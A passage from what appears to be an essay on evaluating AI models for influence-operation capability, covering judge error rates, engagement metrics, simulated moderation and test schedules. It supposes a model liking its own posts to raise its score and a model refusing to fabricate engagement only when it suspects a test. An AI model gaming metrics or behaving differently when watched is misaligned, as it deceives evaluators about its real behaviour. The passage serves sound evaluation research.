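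That effect was nearly three times as large when two agents played each other as when one agent played against fixed strategies, so interaction can magnify the effect of arbitrary wording choices. In a simulated social network, changing descriptions from bullet points to prose significantly altered how strongly like-minded agents clustered for two of the four models tested. Ye and colleagues recommend checking whether conclusions survive such changes. Evaluators could also show simulated users a message whose effect on people is already known. If a message that moved people by 6 points moves the simulated users by 20, the simulated users are a poor substitute for people.

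Using AI to judge opinions creates another source of error. The judge in InfoOps Bench disagreed with human labels on 7.7 percent of responses. If it were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe responses, a model that really complied 2 percent of the time would appear to comply in

0.02 × 0.923 + 0.98 × 0.077 ≈ 9.4 percent

of cases. Opus 4.8's score of about 3 percent suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes of this kind, at least with that model. Still, the difference between Haiku 4.5 at 9.0 percent and Sonnet 5 at 10.0 percent could easily come from the judge. In a test of influence, the better solution is to ask people what they believe, since even a perfect judge can only read what they write.

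Likes are an even poorer measure of influence. A model that controls forty accounts can give each of its posts 39 likes without reaching a single real person. If a test rewards engagement, the model may learn to like its own posts, which will raise its score without changing anyone's opinion. Evaluators should subtract engagement from the campaign's own accounts and treat the rest only as a sign of reach.

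A sandbox without moderation would make every model look capable of running a crowd of fake accounts. It would also have hidden Opus 4.8's improvement, which appeared mainly under moderation. But simulated moderation may be stricter or more lenient than real moderation. Platforms could help by sharing how long fake accounts typically survive, so that evaluators could set the simulation to match.

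The model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned this possibility far more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use based on its internal activity. So far the effects on its behaviour seem modest. But a model that refuses to fabricate engagement only when it suspects a test would pass when it shouldn't, which is a reason to compare test results with logs of real use.

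Publishing the evaluation is risky because a detailed list of what makes fake accounts survive would help operators as much as researchers. Anthropic has published its scenarios, its scores and a few sample criteria, which gives operators little help but leaves outsiders unable to check the scoring. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design and results, and share working prompts, account-management software and full scoring rules only with vetted evaluators. Independent evaluators backed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, so outside review is possible without full publication.

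### Why plain persuasion tests should stay

The fuller evaluation should not replace the simpler tests. A persuasion test with 2,000 people would cost about $4,800 at the price Chen and colleagues paid for conversations on Prolific. Another laboratory can repeat it with the same topics and instructions, and developers can use it to compare a model before and after a change in training. The fuller evaluation needs a simulated platform, a human team and several thousand participants, and its results depend on many more choices.

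Anthropic published the system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 between 28 May and 1 September 2026, about one a month, so an experiment that asks people for their opinion again after a month would often finish after the next model was released. A practical schedule would be to run persuasion, refusal and simulated campaign tests on every major release, and the full experiment once or twice a year. A sharp rise in a model's coordination score would be a good reason to run the experiment sooner.

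Plain tests, in which a person talks with an AI and then privately answers a question about their beliefs, also measure one danger more directly than the fuller evaluation does. When a trusted assistant argues with one person in private, there is no crowd to simulate and no platform detection to evade, so the test closely resembles the real situation. These tests mainly need to run longer. A single session can't show what happens when someone consults the same assistant every day for a year, and few experiments so far have lasted more than a few weeks.
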